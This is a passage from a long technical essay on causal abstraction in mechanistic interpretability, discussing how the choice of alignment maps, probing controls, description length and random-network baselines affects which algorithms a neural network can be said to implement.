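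Xu and colleagues' measure includes the observer. V is the set of predictors that the observer can use. H_V(Y) is the lowest average surprise that any of them can achieve when predicting Y without evidence, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the true answer. H_V(Y | X) is the same quantity when the predictor can see X. The usable information is the difference:

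I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every function, this is Shannon's measure. If V contains only linear predictors with normally distributed errors of fixed size, it is the variance multiplied by R², the share of the variance that a linear regression explains.

We can compute the usable information in the toy network's hidden layer for two observers, with the four inputs equally likely. One observer can use any predictor, while the other can use only logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the two units into a probability.

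| To predict | Any predictor | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| a AND b | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| a XOR b | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Both columns are correct. The hidden layer determines the XOR, but someone limited to logistic regression can't predict it better than chance.

Here too, the widest class is uninformative about networks, because by Shannon's measure every injective layer of every network holds all the information there is about any property of the input. Only a narrower class can reveal differences between layers. Processing data never adds Shannon information, but it can add usable information, as decrypting a message does. Xu and colleagues describe the explicit assumptions of their measure of usable information "as a feature instead of a bug". *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls the measure "observer-relative" and uses it to make many different comparisons on a single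 scale, in bits.

The comparison with abstraction claims is limited, though, because usable information, like a probe, measures only what an observer can read off the activations. Logistic regression extracts all 0.81 bits about a AND b, but and-first fails under every linear map.

The set V also represents the limits of a particular observer. In cryptography, that observer is the adversary, whose computing power determines which class is right. An alignment map is the researcher's tool, and the researcher's computing power doesn't affect how the network works. Usable information therefore shows that relative claims can have content, but it doesn't help us choose a class of maps.

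### Where to defend the restriction

Sutter and colleagues look for the defense in the encoding assumption that goes with each class of maps. What a negative result shows then depends on that assumption. If the toy network encodes its variables linearly, the failure of and-first shows that the network doesn't use and-first. Without that assumption, the failure shows only that no rotation isolates the variable.

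A positive result depends less on the encoding assumption. If copy-left fits under a rotation, that result holds however networks usually encode information. We need the assumption only to claim that the rotation shows how the network itself stores the variable.

Geiger and colleagues' definition requires a "suitable" class of maps C, but they are inclined to accept implementation relative to "any C at all", because every map that works gives some control over the system. On this view, "suitable" excludes nothing, and the toy network implements copy-left, copy-right and and-first. The remaining question is which of these true claims explains the network's behavior.

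Whether an abstraction under some map is enough depends on what someone wants to know. For a single, precisely defined behavior of one system at one time, Geiger and colleagues find it hard to imagine what more we could demand. But people usually want to know what a system will do on new inputs or after further training, and some maps help with that more than others. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions on maps to differ between brains and artificial networks, and from task to task.

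The two groups could agree about the result of every swap and still describe the toy network differently. Sutter and colleagues would say that we can't say whether it implements and-first until we know something about how it encodes information, while Geiger and colleagues would say that it does, and that we can ask whether this is worth saying.

The permissive definition has an advantage in that new discoveries about encoding can't overturn it. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues left linearity out of their framework for a similar reason. They worried that the linear representation hypothesis was "too restrictive", and wanted to treat each way of dividing a network into features as a hypothesis that experiments could refute. They required only that features behave like separate variables. Setting two different features must give the same result in either order, and when one feature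 is set twice, only the last setting counts. But the coordinates of every alignment map meet this requirement, so it can't replace a restriction on maps.

The permissive definition also creates a problem for claims about representation. On a common view, an internal state represents something because of its role in a computation. If a network implements a vast number of algorithms, it seems to represent all of their variables too. Geiger and colleagues accept that loose constraints on maps may allow too many claims about what a network represents.

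Their own circuit shows how strange the results can be. They conclude that, under their translation, the content "the first pair matches" must be carried by the operation that puts the circuit into the condition of representing that content, not simply by a set of the circuit's states. Most interpretability researchers mean something very different when they say that a network represents something, which is a good reason to prefer Sutter and colleagues' version for claims about representation.

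### Tailored classes, verbal disputes and a regress

If every claim is relative to a class, a researcher might choose the class that gives the desired result. In the table for the toy network, allowing only the map built for and-first reverses every verdict reached under linear maps. The problem with this class is that we needed and-first's answers to build its map, not that it has only one member. The identity also forms a class of one, but we could have written it down before we knew anything about the algorithm.

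The position paper *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes the space of possible alignment maps as "essentially unconstrained" and argues that this makes results hard to reproduce and generalize. It proposes taking constraints from linguistics. For example, in some languages the vowels in a word have to resemble one another, and a theory of this pattern, called vowel harmony, predicts what should change when an experimenter turns a vowel feature on or off.

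Constraints of this kind are helpful because they come from outside the experiment. But a theory of language mainly limits which algorithms are worth testing, and the theorem applies to a linguist's algorithm too. To prevent tailoring, the theory would also have to limit which maps are allowed.

A simpler precaution is to fix the class before the test and use the same class for rival algorithms. Xu and colleagues' results on estimating usable information support this. Their guarantee that a sample estimate will be close to the true value applies to a class chosen independently of the sample, and it weakens as the class becomes more complex. Researchers can also report every class they tried. Someone who starts with the identity, moves on to rotations and then trains larger and larger RevNets until the algorithm fits will have a true claim about the last class, but readers who don't know about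 the earlier failures can't tell how much flexibility the fit required.

A different worry is that relativity turns real disagreements into verbal ones. Suppose one researcher says that the toy network implements and-first, and another denies it. If the first allows all invertible maps and the second only linear maps, both are right, and they don't disagree about the network. Such disputes probably happen, which is a reason to state the class. *Your causal variables are irreducibly subjective*, a LessWrong post, prompted a discussion of a similar problem with the choice of variables. One participant defends such choices as long as researchers share the "subjective" parts of their modeling along with the mathematics and the plots, and warns that they will otherwise talk past each other.

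Some disagreements remain after the class is stated. Once both researchers have settled on linear maps, the question about and-first has a single right answer, which the calculation above gives. They may also disagree about which class to rely on when they plan a change to the network. That disagreement is also substantive, since one of them may predict the effects of the change correctly and the other may not.

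The hardest objection to answer concerns how researchers justify their choice of class. They might defend linear maps by citing evidence that networks encode variables linearly, but much of that evidence comes from methods that search only for linear structure. Sutter and colleagues raise this problem themselves, asking what we can learn about encoding hypotheses from methods that already assume them. If researchers need a second assumption to support the first, they will have to justify that one too.

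The reasoning is not completely circular, however, because a test with linear maps doesn't assume that linear maps will succeed. We tested and-first with only linear maps, and it failed. If, across many networks, linear maps fitted one algorithm well and its rivals badly, that would be some evidence that the networks encode variables linearly. But these tests can't detect a variable that a network encodes in some other way, because a linear search can't distinguish it from a variable that isn't there. To detect such a variable, researchers need another kind of evidence, such as facts about the architecture.

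Geiger and colleagues' approach offers another way to stop the regress. If an explanation is meant to predict what a network will do on new inputs, we can test it without an alignment map by running the network on those inputs and comparing its outputs with the predictions.

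## Whether a fixed class of maps singles out one algorithm

Choosing a class of maps rules out some algorithms, but several can remain. Under linear maps, the toy XOR network implements both copy-left, which stores the first bit, and copy-right, which stores the second. So the network does implement copy-left, but it doesn't follow that copy-left is *the* algorithm it uses.

The two algorithms are compatible, even though they can predict different outputs when we force v to the same value. v is h1 for copy-left and h2 for copy-right, so the predictions concern different changes to the network, and both are correct. A more detailed algorithm, copy-both, stores each bit in its own variable and also fits the toy network. Dropping its second variable gives copy-left and dropping its first gives copy-right, so both are partial descriptions of the same process.

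Any network with one hidden layer that implements copy-left also implements copy-right, and vice versa. Suppose copy-left fits, with v assigned to some of the hidden layer's coordinates. Putting v's coordinates from input y into a run on input x produces the same hidden layer as putting the other coordinates from x into a run on y. For this hidden layer, copy-left predicts the first bit of y XOR the second bit of x. Copy-right, with its variable assigned to the other coordinates, predicts the same output, so it also fits.

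Two of the algorithms that Sutter and colleagues tested on hierarchical equality are also compatible, because "left equality relation" is "both equality relations" with one variable dropped. Any map that fits "both equality relations" perfectly also fits "left equality relation". Yet linear maps in the first layer scored lower for "left equality relation", probably because the search failed to find a good map.

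Geiger and colleagues treat this kind of multiplicity as normal in computation. For example, Adam is one of many versions of stochastic gradient descent, and a program that runs Adam also has to fix details such as the learning rate. The program can be correctly described as running stochastic gradient descent, as running Adam, or as running Adam with those specific details.

### Two algorithms that conflict

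Other pairs of algorithms can't be combined in this way. Suppose we keep the toy network's hidden layer but change the output rule to give 1 when h1 and h2 differ by more than ½. The network still computes XOR, and copy-left still fits with v as h1.

Another algorithm, answer-first, stores v = a XOR b and then outputs v. We rotate the hidden layer by 45 degrees, so that one coordinate is (h2 − h1)/√2, and assign v to that coordinate. Each swap replaces the base input's difference between h1 and h2 with the source input's, so the network outputs the source's answer, as answer-first predicts. Both algorithms now score 16 out of 16 under linear maps.

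No single map can hold both variables in this layer. If one coordinate held a and the other held the answer, swapping a alone would leave the output unchanged, but under copy-left, changing a changes the output. The two algorithms differ on whether the network has already compared the bits by this layer, and allowing only linear maps doesn't single out either one.

Allowing only the identity map would favor copy-left, as long as v is assigned a single unit. If v is assigned the whole layer, answer-first fits every network that solves the task, because each swap replaces the entire run with another.

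### An exhaustive search in small networks

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every candidate. The networks took two bits as input, had two hidden layers of two to five units each, and learned logic gates such as XOR. The researchers searched for explanations in two ways:

- **Algorithm first.** They listed formulas for the gate, built from "and", "or" and "not". For each formula, they tried every way of assigning its intermediate steps to groups of neurons, and kept the assignments with an IIA of 100%.
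- **Circuit first.** They looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that solve the task on their own. They then labeled each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate consistent with its activations.

The algorithm-first search is more relevant here because it tests abstraction claims with interchange interventions. It also uses the narrowest class of maps, which allows only groups of neurons and no rotations.

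One XOR network with three units per layer had 159 assignments that worked perfectly when just two algorithms were tested, with some for each algorithm. The same network contained 85 circuits, averaging about 536 interpretations each. In the basic setup, an average of 2.7 algorithms passed per network, with about 2.8 assignments per algorithm. As the layers grew from two units to five, the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700, and that of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of networks had exactly one perfect assignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

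These totals overstate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues call two explanations "incompatible" if they propose different algorithms, or the same algorithm in different parts of the network. By this standard copy-left and copy-right are incompatible, although copy-both contains them both.

Many of the circuit interpretations also differ very little. The researchers list all 24 interpretations of one circuit, and the first four differ only in how two gates would treat combinations of values that no input produces. One neuron computes "not both" in half of the 24 and "neither" in the other half. This neuron has three levels of activation, depending on how many input bits are 1, and the two readings differ only in whether the middle level counts as 1 or 0.

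The list of passing algorithms for the same network is more informative. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four passed:

| Passing formula | Middle neuron, first layer | Outer neurons, first layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A or B) and not (A and B) | not (A and B) | one holds A or B | not used |
| not [(A and B) or not (A or B)] | A and B | one holds not (A or B) | not used |
| not [(A and B) or not (A or B)] and (A or B) | A and B | one holds A or B, the other its negation | one neuron holds the XOR |
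| not {[(A and B) or not (A or B)] or not (A or B)} | A and B | both hold not (A or B) | one neuron holds the negated XOR |

The first two formulas differ only in which values we call 1 and which we call 0, as do the last two. All four use the middle neuron to detect whether both bits are 1, and at least one outer neuron to detect whether either is.

However, the formulas on the list can't all have an IIA of 100% as the paper defines it. Suppose the base is (0, 0) and we give one outer neuron its value from (0, 1). The first two formulas predict an output of 1. The last two predict 0, because they use both outer neurons and the other one still encodes that neither bit is 1. The network can give only one output, so at most one pair can be right. Either the search used a looser test than the definition, or the list contains an error. Keeping only the pair that passes the stated test leaves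 one algorithm written in two ways.

The number of explanations fell as a network had to learn more gates at once, up to about four. Networks that perform more tasks may therefore be less ambiguous, but the evidence from larger networks is thin. Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, but they did not test rival algorithms on it.

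### When two algorithms count as the same

Counting algorithms requires a rule for when two algorithms are the same. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes interpretive equivalence, under which two algorithms are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

The formal definition of approximate equivalence builds on causal abstraction. For a fixed network architecture and class of maps, an algorithm's implementations are all the settings of the weights under which the algorithm is an abstraction of the network. Two algorithms are approximately equivalent if every implementation of each is close to some implementation of the other, where closeness depends on the activations.

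Under this rule, copy-left and copy-right are equivalent for networks with one hidden layer, by the argument about swapping the other coordinates. Copy-left and and-first are not equivalent under linear maps, because the toy network implements only copy-left. With unrestricted maps, nearly all algorithms for a task are equivalent, by the theorem. So once a class of maps is fixed, we can use the rule to merge equivalent algorithms, but we can't use it to choose the class.

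The paper also offers a way to test whether two networks share an algorithm without knowing what the algorithm is. The test makes variants of each network by altering components that don't matter for the task. It then checks whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. Closeness is how well a linear function can predict one set of activations from the other. The score is near 1 if the network's own variants are closer only about half the time, and 0 if they are always closer.

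The clearest trial used a task with known algorithms, that of checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. The researchers built transformers by hand to run six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count its entries, and made 100 variants of each. Pairs of networks running the same algorithm scored high. Pairs running different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged only 0.01. The score therefore seems to capture degrees of similarity that a pass-or-fail test would miss.

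They also compared language models on indirect object identification, where earlier work had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between them.

These results suggest that we can measure whether two networks use the same algorithm, even when several descriptions fit each network. But the test relies on linear similarity, so it could miss a shared algorithm that two networks encode in different nonlinear ways. In the paper's proofs, very different activations imply different algorithms, up to some slack, but similar activations imply equivalent algorithms only if the implementations of each algorithm are much alike.

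### What the passing algorithms share

We may be able to avoid choosing among the passing algorithms by asserting only what they have in common. This works well for the XOR network of Méloux and colleagues, where all four formulas detect "both" and "either" in the first layer. We can report that without deciding how the network combines them.

This works only because the search left out very coarse algorithms. If v may take up a whole layer, answer-first passes too, and from it we learn only one thing about the interior, that the layer determines the answer. What all passing algorithms share can't be more informative than the least informative of them.

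It is better to report every claim that passes, together with its map. For the original toy network, copy-both summarizes copy-left and copy-right. For the network with the changed output rule, we can report that swapping h1 has the effect of swapping a, and that swapping the difference between h1 and h2 has the effect of swapping the answer. Both statements are true and informative, even though no single map for the layer combines them. The claims that fail belong in the report too, because they distinguish this network from others that solve the same task.

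We also can't simply choose the algorithm with the highest IIA. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that almost implements the hierarchical equality algorithm but treats one pair of different objects as the same. An algorithm with the same mistake would fit the network perfectly, but we can only say that the network misrepresents those objects by comparing it with the correct algorithm. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler, correct algorithm may sometimes be the better explanation, even though its IIA is lower.

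### Does excluding some algorithms give a claim content?

Méloux and colleagues call the number of surviving explanations "a serious identifiability problem". On the most pessimistic reading of their results, restricting the maps does not restore the content that interpretability claims lose under the theorem. Researchers still have several explanations of how a network computes XOR and no agreed way to choose among them. Preferring the simplest doesn't obviously help, since Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is reason enough to dismiss a very different explanation.

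On the other reading, the test is informative because it rules out most of the candidates, even though it leaves more than one. In the example with 56 formulas, 52 failed. If all 56 had seemed equally likely beforehand, narrowing them to four would provide 3.8 of the 5.8 bits needed to identify one. With unrestricted maps, and given the theorem's other assumptions, the test would have ruled out none of the formulas.

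This second reading is right that claims relative to a narrow class of maps have content. A claim has content if it could have been false, and these claims often are false, as one was for the rival formula in the networks that Sutter and colleagues trained to follow a chosen algorithm. The pessimistic reading is also right that a perfect score doesn't justify saying "the algorithm". Méloux and colleagues collect phrases such as "the circuit" from published work as signs that researchers assume uniqueness.

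Méloux and colleagues leave open whether uniqueness matters. They suggest that researchers could accept several explanations if each one helps to predict or control the network. Those who want a single explanation would need stricter criteria, such as requiring it to account for every part of the network or to pass several kinds of test. They also point to physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics start from different quantities but make the same predictions.

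The analogy with physics fits only some cases. For ordinary mechanical systems, we can convert either formulation into the other, much as we can rewrite the first XOR formula as the second. The analogy doesn't fit copy-left and answer-first, because they differ on whether the network has already compared the bits by a given layer. That difference matters to someone who wants to know at which layer the network compares the bits, but not to someone who only wants to know whether it computes XOR correctly.

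The number of exclusions also depends on the list of candidates. The 56 formulas used only three kinds of gate and a limited depth, and nobody has a complete list of candidate algorithms for a language model. A researcher who tests two algorithms and finds that only one passes has excluded the other, but has learned nothing about untested algorithms.

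## What can justify a class of maps

We can learn how a network works from a test with linear maps only if linear maps are the right ones to try. Researchers usually defend a class of maps with evidence about how networks encode information. They can also limit how complicated a map may be, compare trained networks with random ones, or take constraints from a theory outside the experiment.

### Linear and nonlinear codes

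Most research on language models has used linear maps to look for variables. Geiger and colleagues list examples from arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, truthfulness and syntax, and they know of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues, however, point out that networks compute nonlinear functions, so we have no reason to expect in advance that they store concepts linearly. They cite several papers as strong evidence that some concepts are stored nonlinearly.

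Part of this disagreement is about the word "linear". *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2025), which they cite, found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Suppose the circle lies in a plane, with Monday at (1, 0). Tuesday is then at about (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). If the variable "day" is assigned only the first coordinate, Tuesday and Sunday have the same value, so no swap can distinguish them. Assigning it both coordinates lets a swap replace the whole day. A linear map onto two dimensions therefore captures the circle, and Geiger and colleagues describe such features as linear but multi-dimensional.

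Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that language models store a number roughly as a point on a helix. One coordinate grows with the number, and four pairs of coordinates trace circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. Sutter and colleagues count this as evidence of nonlinear codes too, but a linear map that assigns all nine coordinates to v can swap one number for another.

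Linear maps can fail on the same helix if the algorithm handles the digits separately. Suppose the base is 39, the source is 50, and the algorithm takes only the tens digit from the source, which gives 59. The three shorter circles depend only on the last digit, so we keep their values from 39. The longest circle and the straight coordinate depend on both digits, so we take their values from 50. The result has the position of 50 but a last digit of 9, and the nearest number ending in 9 is 49. Nothing in the code makes the later layers treat this pattern as 59. Whether linear maps are flexible enough therefore depends on the algorithm's variables as well as on the network's code.

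Csordás and colleagues (2024) found a code that linear maps can't separate into its parts at all. They trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, to repeat it. In the resulting "onion" code, a vector's direction identifies the symbol, and its order of magnitude gives the symbol's position. In a simplified version, the first symbol adds 1 to its own coordinate, the second adds 0.1 and the third adds 0.01. The sequence "aba" is then 1.01 on the coordinate for a and 0.1 on the one for b.

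Changing the first symbol from a to b moves the activations in the same direction as changing the third, but a hundred times as far. A linear map that puts the first change in v's coordinates must put the third there too, so every swap of those coordinates affects both positions. A nonlinear map that splits each number into its digits could separate them. The smallest networks had only this onion code, while larger ones had linear codes, so networks may use the onion code when they are short of space.

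Sometimes a code looks nonlinear because we probe for the wrong variable. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) studied a GPT model trained on games of Othello and concluded that it stored the board in a nonlinear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then found a linear code in the same kind of model by probing for whether each disc belonged to the player about to move, rather than whether it was black or white. A disc's color is the XOR of its ownership and whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't compute the XOR of two bits that are encoded separately.

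For pretrained language models, then, the evidence favors linear maps that can give several coordinates to each variable, not maps limited to one coordinate per variable. We can infer little from it about other kinds of networks.

### The renewed case for neurons

Justifying the identity map takes a stronger assumption, that networks keep each variable in its own neurons. By 2023 many researchers had given up on this assumption. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons.

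In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued that the field had misread its main examples. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two "poles". Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Many apparent mixtures of jobs turn out to reflect how a neuron's job changed over time. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

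*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description of a model as sparse autoencoders do. A sparse autoencoder is a separate model trained to re-describe activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero in the expert layers of another Qwen model raised its loss by only 2.9%. Given short written descriptions of the neurons, another model could also tell passages on which a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.

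Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what each neuron adds to the model's output instead of what makes it fire. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

The critics have evidence too. Tigges and colleagues' sparsity figures come from a single model, and *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 models. As the Gemma 3 models grew, the share of neurons needed to keep the rise in loss within 2.9% fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that neurons explain the older image model AlexNet less well than principal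 components, the directions along which activations vary most. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) collects reactions to the essay. Chris Potts, who helped develop distributed alignment search, considers it little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds it interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall picture much.

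Even if Cammarata is right, the identity map may not be the right one for abstraction claims. A neuron can have one job while a variable is spread over hundreds of neurons, and two variables can share some of them. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that adds the name "John" in two unrelated cases, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. If an algorithm has one variable for the tool and another for the Gospel's author, the neuron would have to belong to both variables' groups, but constructive abstraction requires groups that don't overlap.

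The answer may also differ between parts of one model. These results concern the hidden units of a transformer's multilayer perceptrons, where a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, doesn't expect superposition in those units but does expect something like it in the residual stream, the running total that every block reads from and adds to. If so, a researcher could defend the identity map for the hidden units but would still need rotations for the residual stream.

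### Testing an assumption with a method that relies on it

Much of the evidence for linear codes comes from linear searches. If researchers count every success as evidence for linear codes, and take every failure to mean that the network doesn't use the variable, then no result can count against the assumption that codes are linear, and a long list of successes supports it less than it seems to.

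A linear map's failure to find a variable does count against a linear code if we know that the network stores the variable. We know this about the recurrent networks, because a network can't repeat a sequence unless it has stored every symbol. When linear maps failed on the smallest networks, the code therefore could not have been linear. Csordás and colleagues could then test a specific alternative, a nonlinear but still quite restricted map with a trained scaling factor for each position.

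Few tasks for language models have this property. For example, a model can add two numbers without storing a carry, so when a linear search for the carry fails, we can't tell whether linear maps are too restrictive or the hypothesis is wrong.

Sutter and colleagues suggest comparing several classes on the same network. In their comparison on indirect object identification, the score of linear maps rose with the model's accuracy. This inclined them towards linear codes, but they couldn't justify the inference. It needs a reason to think that the model solves the task by the algorithm they tested. If the model used another algorithm, the right class of maps should give a low score even at the end of training. The comparison therefore replaces an assumption about the code with one about the algorithm.

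### What probing tried

If we can't establish the code, we could accept maps of any form and penalize complicated ones. Researchers who trained probes debated the same choice, because a small probe may miss information that a layer holds and a large one may learn the task by itself. Sutter and colleagues see their own dilemma as a revival of that debate, which they consider unresolved.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks for probes, such as those that predict parts of speech from a network's activations. They gave each word an arbitrary label, so that "cat" might always be 17, and trained the same kind of probe to predict the labels. The network's training doesn't involve these labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorizing which word has which label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the original task minus accuracy on the control task. In the language model ELMo, probes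 on the first layer were slightly more accurate at parts of speech than probes on the second, but probes on the second were much more selective.

We can carry the idea over to the toy network. A control algorithm gives the right answer on ordinary runs and decides the output of each of the 12 swaps between different inputs by a coin flip. There are 4,096 such algorithms. If we score each on the toy network under the best choice of hidden units and average the results, we get these figures, out of 16:

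| Class of maps | Copy-left | And-first | Average control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The identity alone | 16 | 11 | 11.6 |
| All invertible maps | 16 | 16 | 16 |

Under the identity map, copy-left beats the average control by more than four pairs, while and-first does slightly worse than a set of coin flips. With unrestricted maps, selectivity is zero for everything.

Sutter and colleagues note that *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) already applied control tasks to causal abstraction. But a control task with arbitrary answers detects only maps that memorize, not maps that compute the answer themselves. The RevNets that succeeded on random language models could have computed the answer from the names and their order. Such a map would do badly on the arbitrary control, which has no rule to learn, so the real algorithm would look highly selective even on a network that had learned nothing.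 A better control is a rival algorithm that is just as regular as the one under test, such as the second formula for the task with three pairs of objects. The most flexible RevNets fitted both formulas.

Pimentel and colleagues argued instead, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), that if a probe is supposed to measure how much information a layer holds, we should use the best probe we can find, however large. But a layer can't hold more information about a sentence than the sentence does, so this measure alone can't show what the network has contributed. Pimentel later worked with Sutter to prove the theorem about unrestricted maps, which shows a similar limit for interventions.

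*Pareto Probing* (Pimentel et al., 2020) proposes reporting probe accuracy at every level of complexity. It keeps each probe for which no other is both simpler and more accurate, and describes the layer by the whole set. The equivalent for alignment maps would be a curve of IIA against map complexity. On the toy network, copy-left scores 16 even with the simplest map. And-first scores 11 with the identity map, 13 with a rotation and 16 only with a much more complicated map. Copy-left does at least as well at every level, so we can prefer it without deciding how to trade accuracy against complexity.

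When the curves cross, we have to decide how to rank the algorithms. Suppose one algorithm scores 90% under the identity map and 92% under a rotation, while another scores 70% and 100%. The ranking then depends on how much we trust rotations, which we can't determine from the curves.

### Description length and the missing exchange rate

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measured both the complexity and the accuracy of a probe in bits. They calculated how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the network's activations. A probe that predicts the labels well shortens the message, but the bits needed to describe the probe are added to the total. In one version, the sender transmits a few labels, both sides train the same probe on them, and the sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next batch. The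 total is shorter when the probe can learn the pattern from a few examples than when it has to memorize the labels.

For an alignment map, the message would be the algorithm's outputs after each swap, and the receiver would have the network. On the toy network, spelling out the outputs of the 12 swaps between different inputs takes 12 bits. For copy-left, the sender only has to say which of the three choices of hidden units holds v, which takes 1.6 bits, and the receiver can run the network to get the outputs. For and-first, the best choice of units is wrong on 5 of the 12 swaps, and naming the units and correcting the errors takes about 13 bits. The unrestricted map that fits and-first saves nothing either, because selecting it from the 4,096 possibilities takes 12 bits. By this measure, the network supplies nearly all the information needed for copy-left and none of it for and-first.

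Description length lets us weigh a map's complexity against its errors because it measures both in bits, but which map it favors depends on how many swaps we include. Suppose a linear map gets 90% of two-way answers right. Correcting its errors takes about 0.47 bits per swap. A nonlinear map that makes no errors but takes a million more bits to describe has the longer total description on 100,000 swaps and the shorter one on 3 million. Nobody has a natural number of swaps to propose, because we can generate as many as we like.

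Which map counts as simpler also depends on how we describe maps. A rotation of a layer with 1,024 units, the width of the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, has 523,776 free angles. The nonlinear map for the onion code had one scaling factor for each position, so it can be the simpler of the two if we count parameters. Counting layers or measuring the size of the weights may reverse the ranking.

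A penalty on complicated maps makes sense only if networks tend to use simple codes. If a network stored its variables in a complicated form, the penalty would lead us to reject the right map. So the penalty is an assumption about encoding, though a less rigid one than linearity. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that networks learn in a way that favors short descriptions, but they use it to explain why simple algorithms are good hypotheses. This doesn't show that the maps are simple too, because an algorithm can be simple even if the map that connects it to the neurons is complicated.

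Researchers can avoid setting a rate if they choose the map without looking at the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues list an unsupervised method by Burns and colleagues (2023) among the responses to the probing problem, because it finds a direction in a model's activations without any labels. An alignment map could likewise come from the activations alone. For example, principal components give a rotation that we can compute before we have any hypothesis, so the map can't contain the algorithm's answers. But the directions with the most variation may not be the ones that matter. In the toy network, the hidden layer's activations for the four inputs form a square and vary equally in every direction, so principal components don't favor any rotation.

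### Random networks as a baseline

An experimenter can also measure directly how much a class of maps contributes by training maps on a network with random weights. If a class fits the trained network but not the random one, the difference must come from training. For the 410M Pythia model, eight-layer RevNets fail this test because they scored about 100% on both networks. Linear maps do better, since their score roughly followed the model's accuracy.

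This test is easy to run, and failing it is a good reason to distrust a class, but passing it is limited evidence. Even linear maps don't always pass. Sutter and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which linear methods scored above chance on random models, so researchers have to run the baseline for each task rather than assume that rotations will pass.

Random networks are also not a neutral baseline, because training can make information harder to reach as well as easier. The RevNets fitted the two smallest Pythia models better before training than after it, so subtracting the baseline would give a negative number. That number would reflect how training changed the geometry of the activations, and couldn't be read as the amount of the algorithm in the trained model. A trained network that fails the task would often be a fairer comparison, since training has shaped its activations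 too.

Finally, the baseline does little to separate rival algorithms. On the task with three pairs, RevNets often fitted both formulas well on random networks and almost perfectly on trained ones, so subtracting the baseline doesn't help us choose between them. The baseline can show that a network has learned something relevant to the task, but not how it solves the task.

### Theory from outside the experiment

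The remaining proposal is to limit the maps using an established theory of the subject matter. In *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Salhan and Voudouris propose allowing only maps onto subspaces that are consistent with known rules of language, and measuring how widely the map spreads each variable over the network.

Their examples come from Turkish. An n before a g takes on the sound at the end of "sing", written ŋ, so "sen" plus "ge" becomes "seŋge". The n doesn't change before a d, as in "sende". If a model has a feature for this rule, switching it off in "seŋge" should produce "senge", and switching it on in "sende" should produce "seŋde". This prediction is demanding because neither form follows the rule, so a model that only copied familiar words would be unlikely to produce them.

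Another prediction is harder to test. The word "kitapta" comes out the same whether its ending starts as "da" or "ta", and Salhan and Voudouris expect their interventions to leave the output unchanged and change only a hidden variable. IIA depends only on outputs, so a swap that did nothing would get a perfect score here. To test the prediction, researchers would need an independent way to identify the hidden variable.

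Salhan and Voudouris's slides present a research program but no results, so we don't yet know whether linguistic rules exclude many maps in practice. The rules can't prevent triviality by themselves, because the theorem also applies to algorithms that linguists propose, but they are more useful when combined with a narrow class of maps. If linguists say that several rules depend on the same feature, a researcher can require one set of coordinates to work for all of them, which makes a rotation much less likely to succeed by chance.

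Using the theory as a filter is risky, though. Linguists developed these rules to describe human languages, and a network may produce the same words in some other way. If we discard every map that doesn't match the rules, we may never notice if it does. It is safer to take the hypothesis and the predicted outputs from the theory, and to include at least one rival that a linguist would reject.

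## Prediction on new inputs as a test of a map

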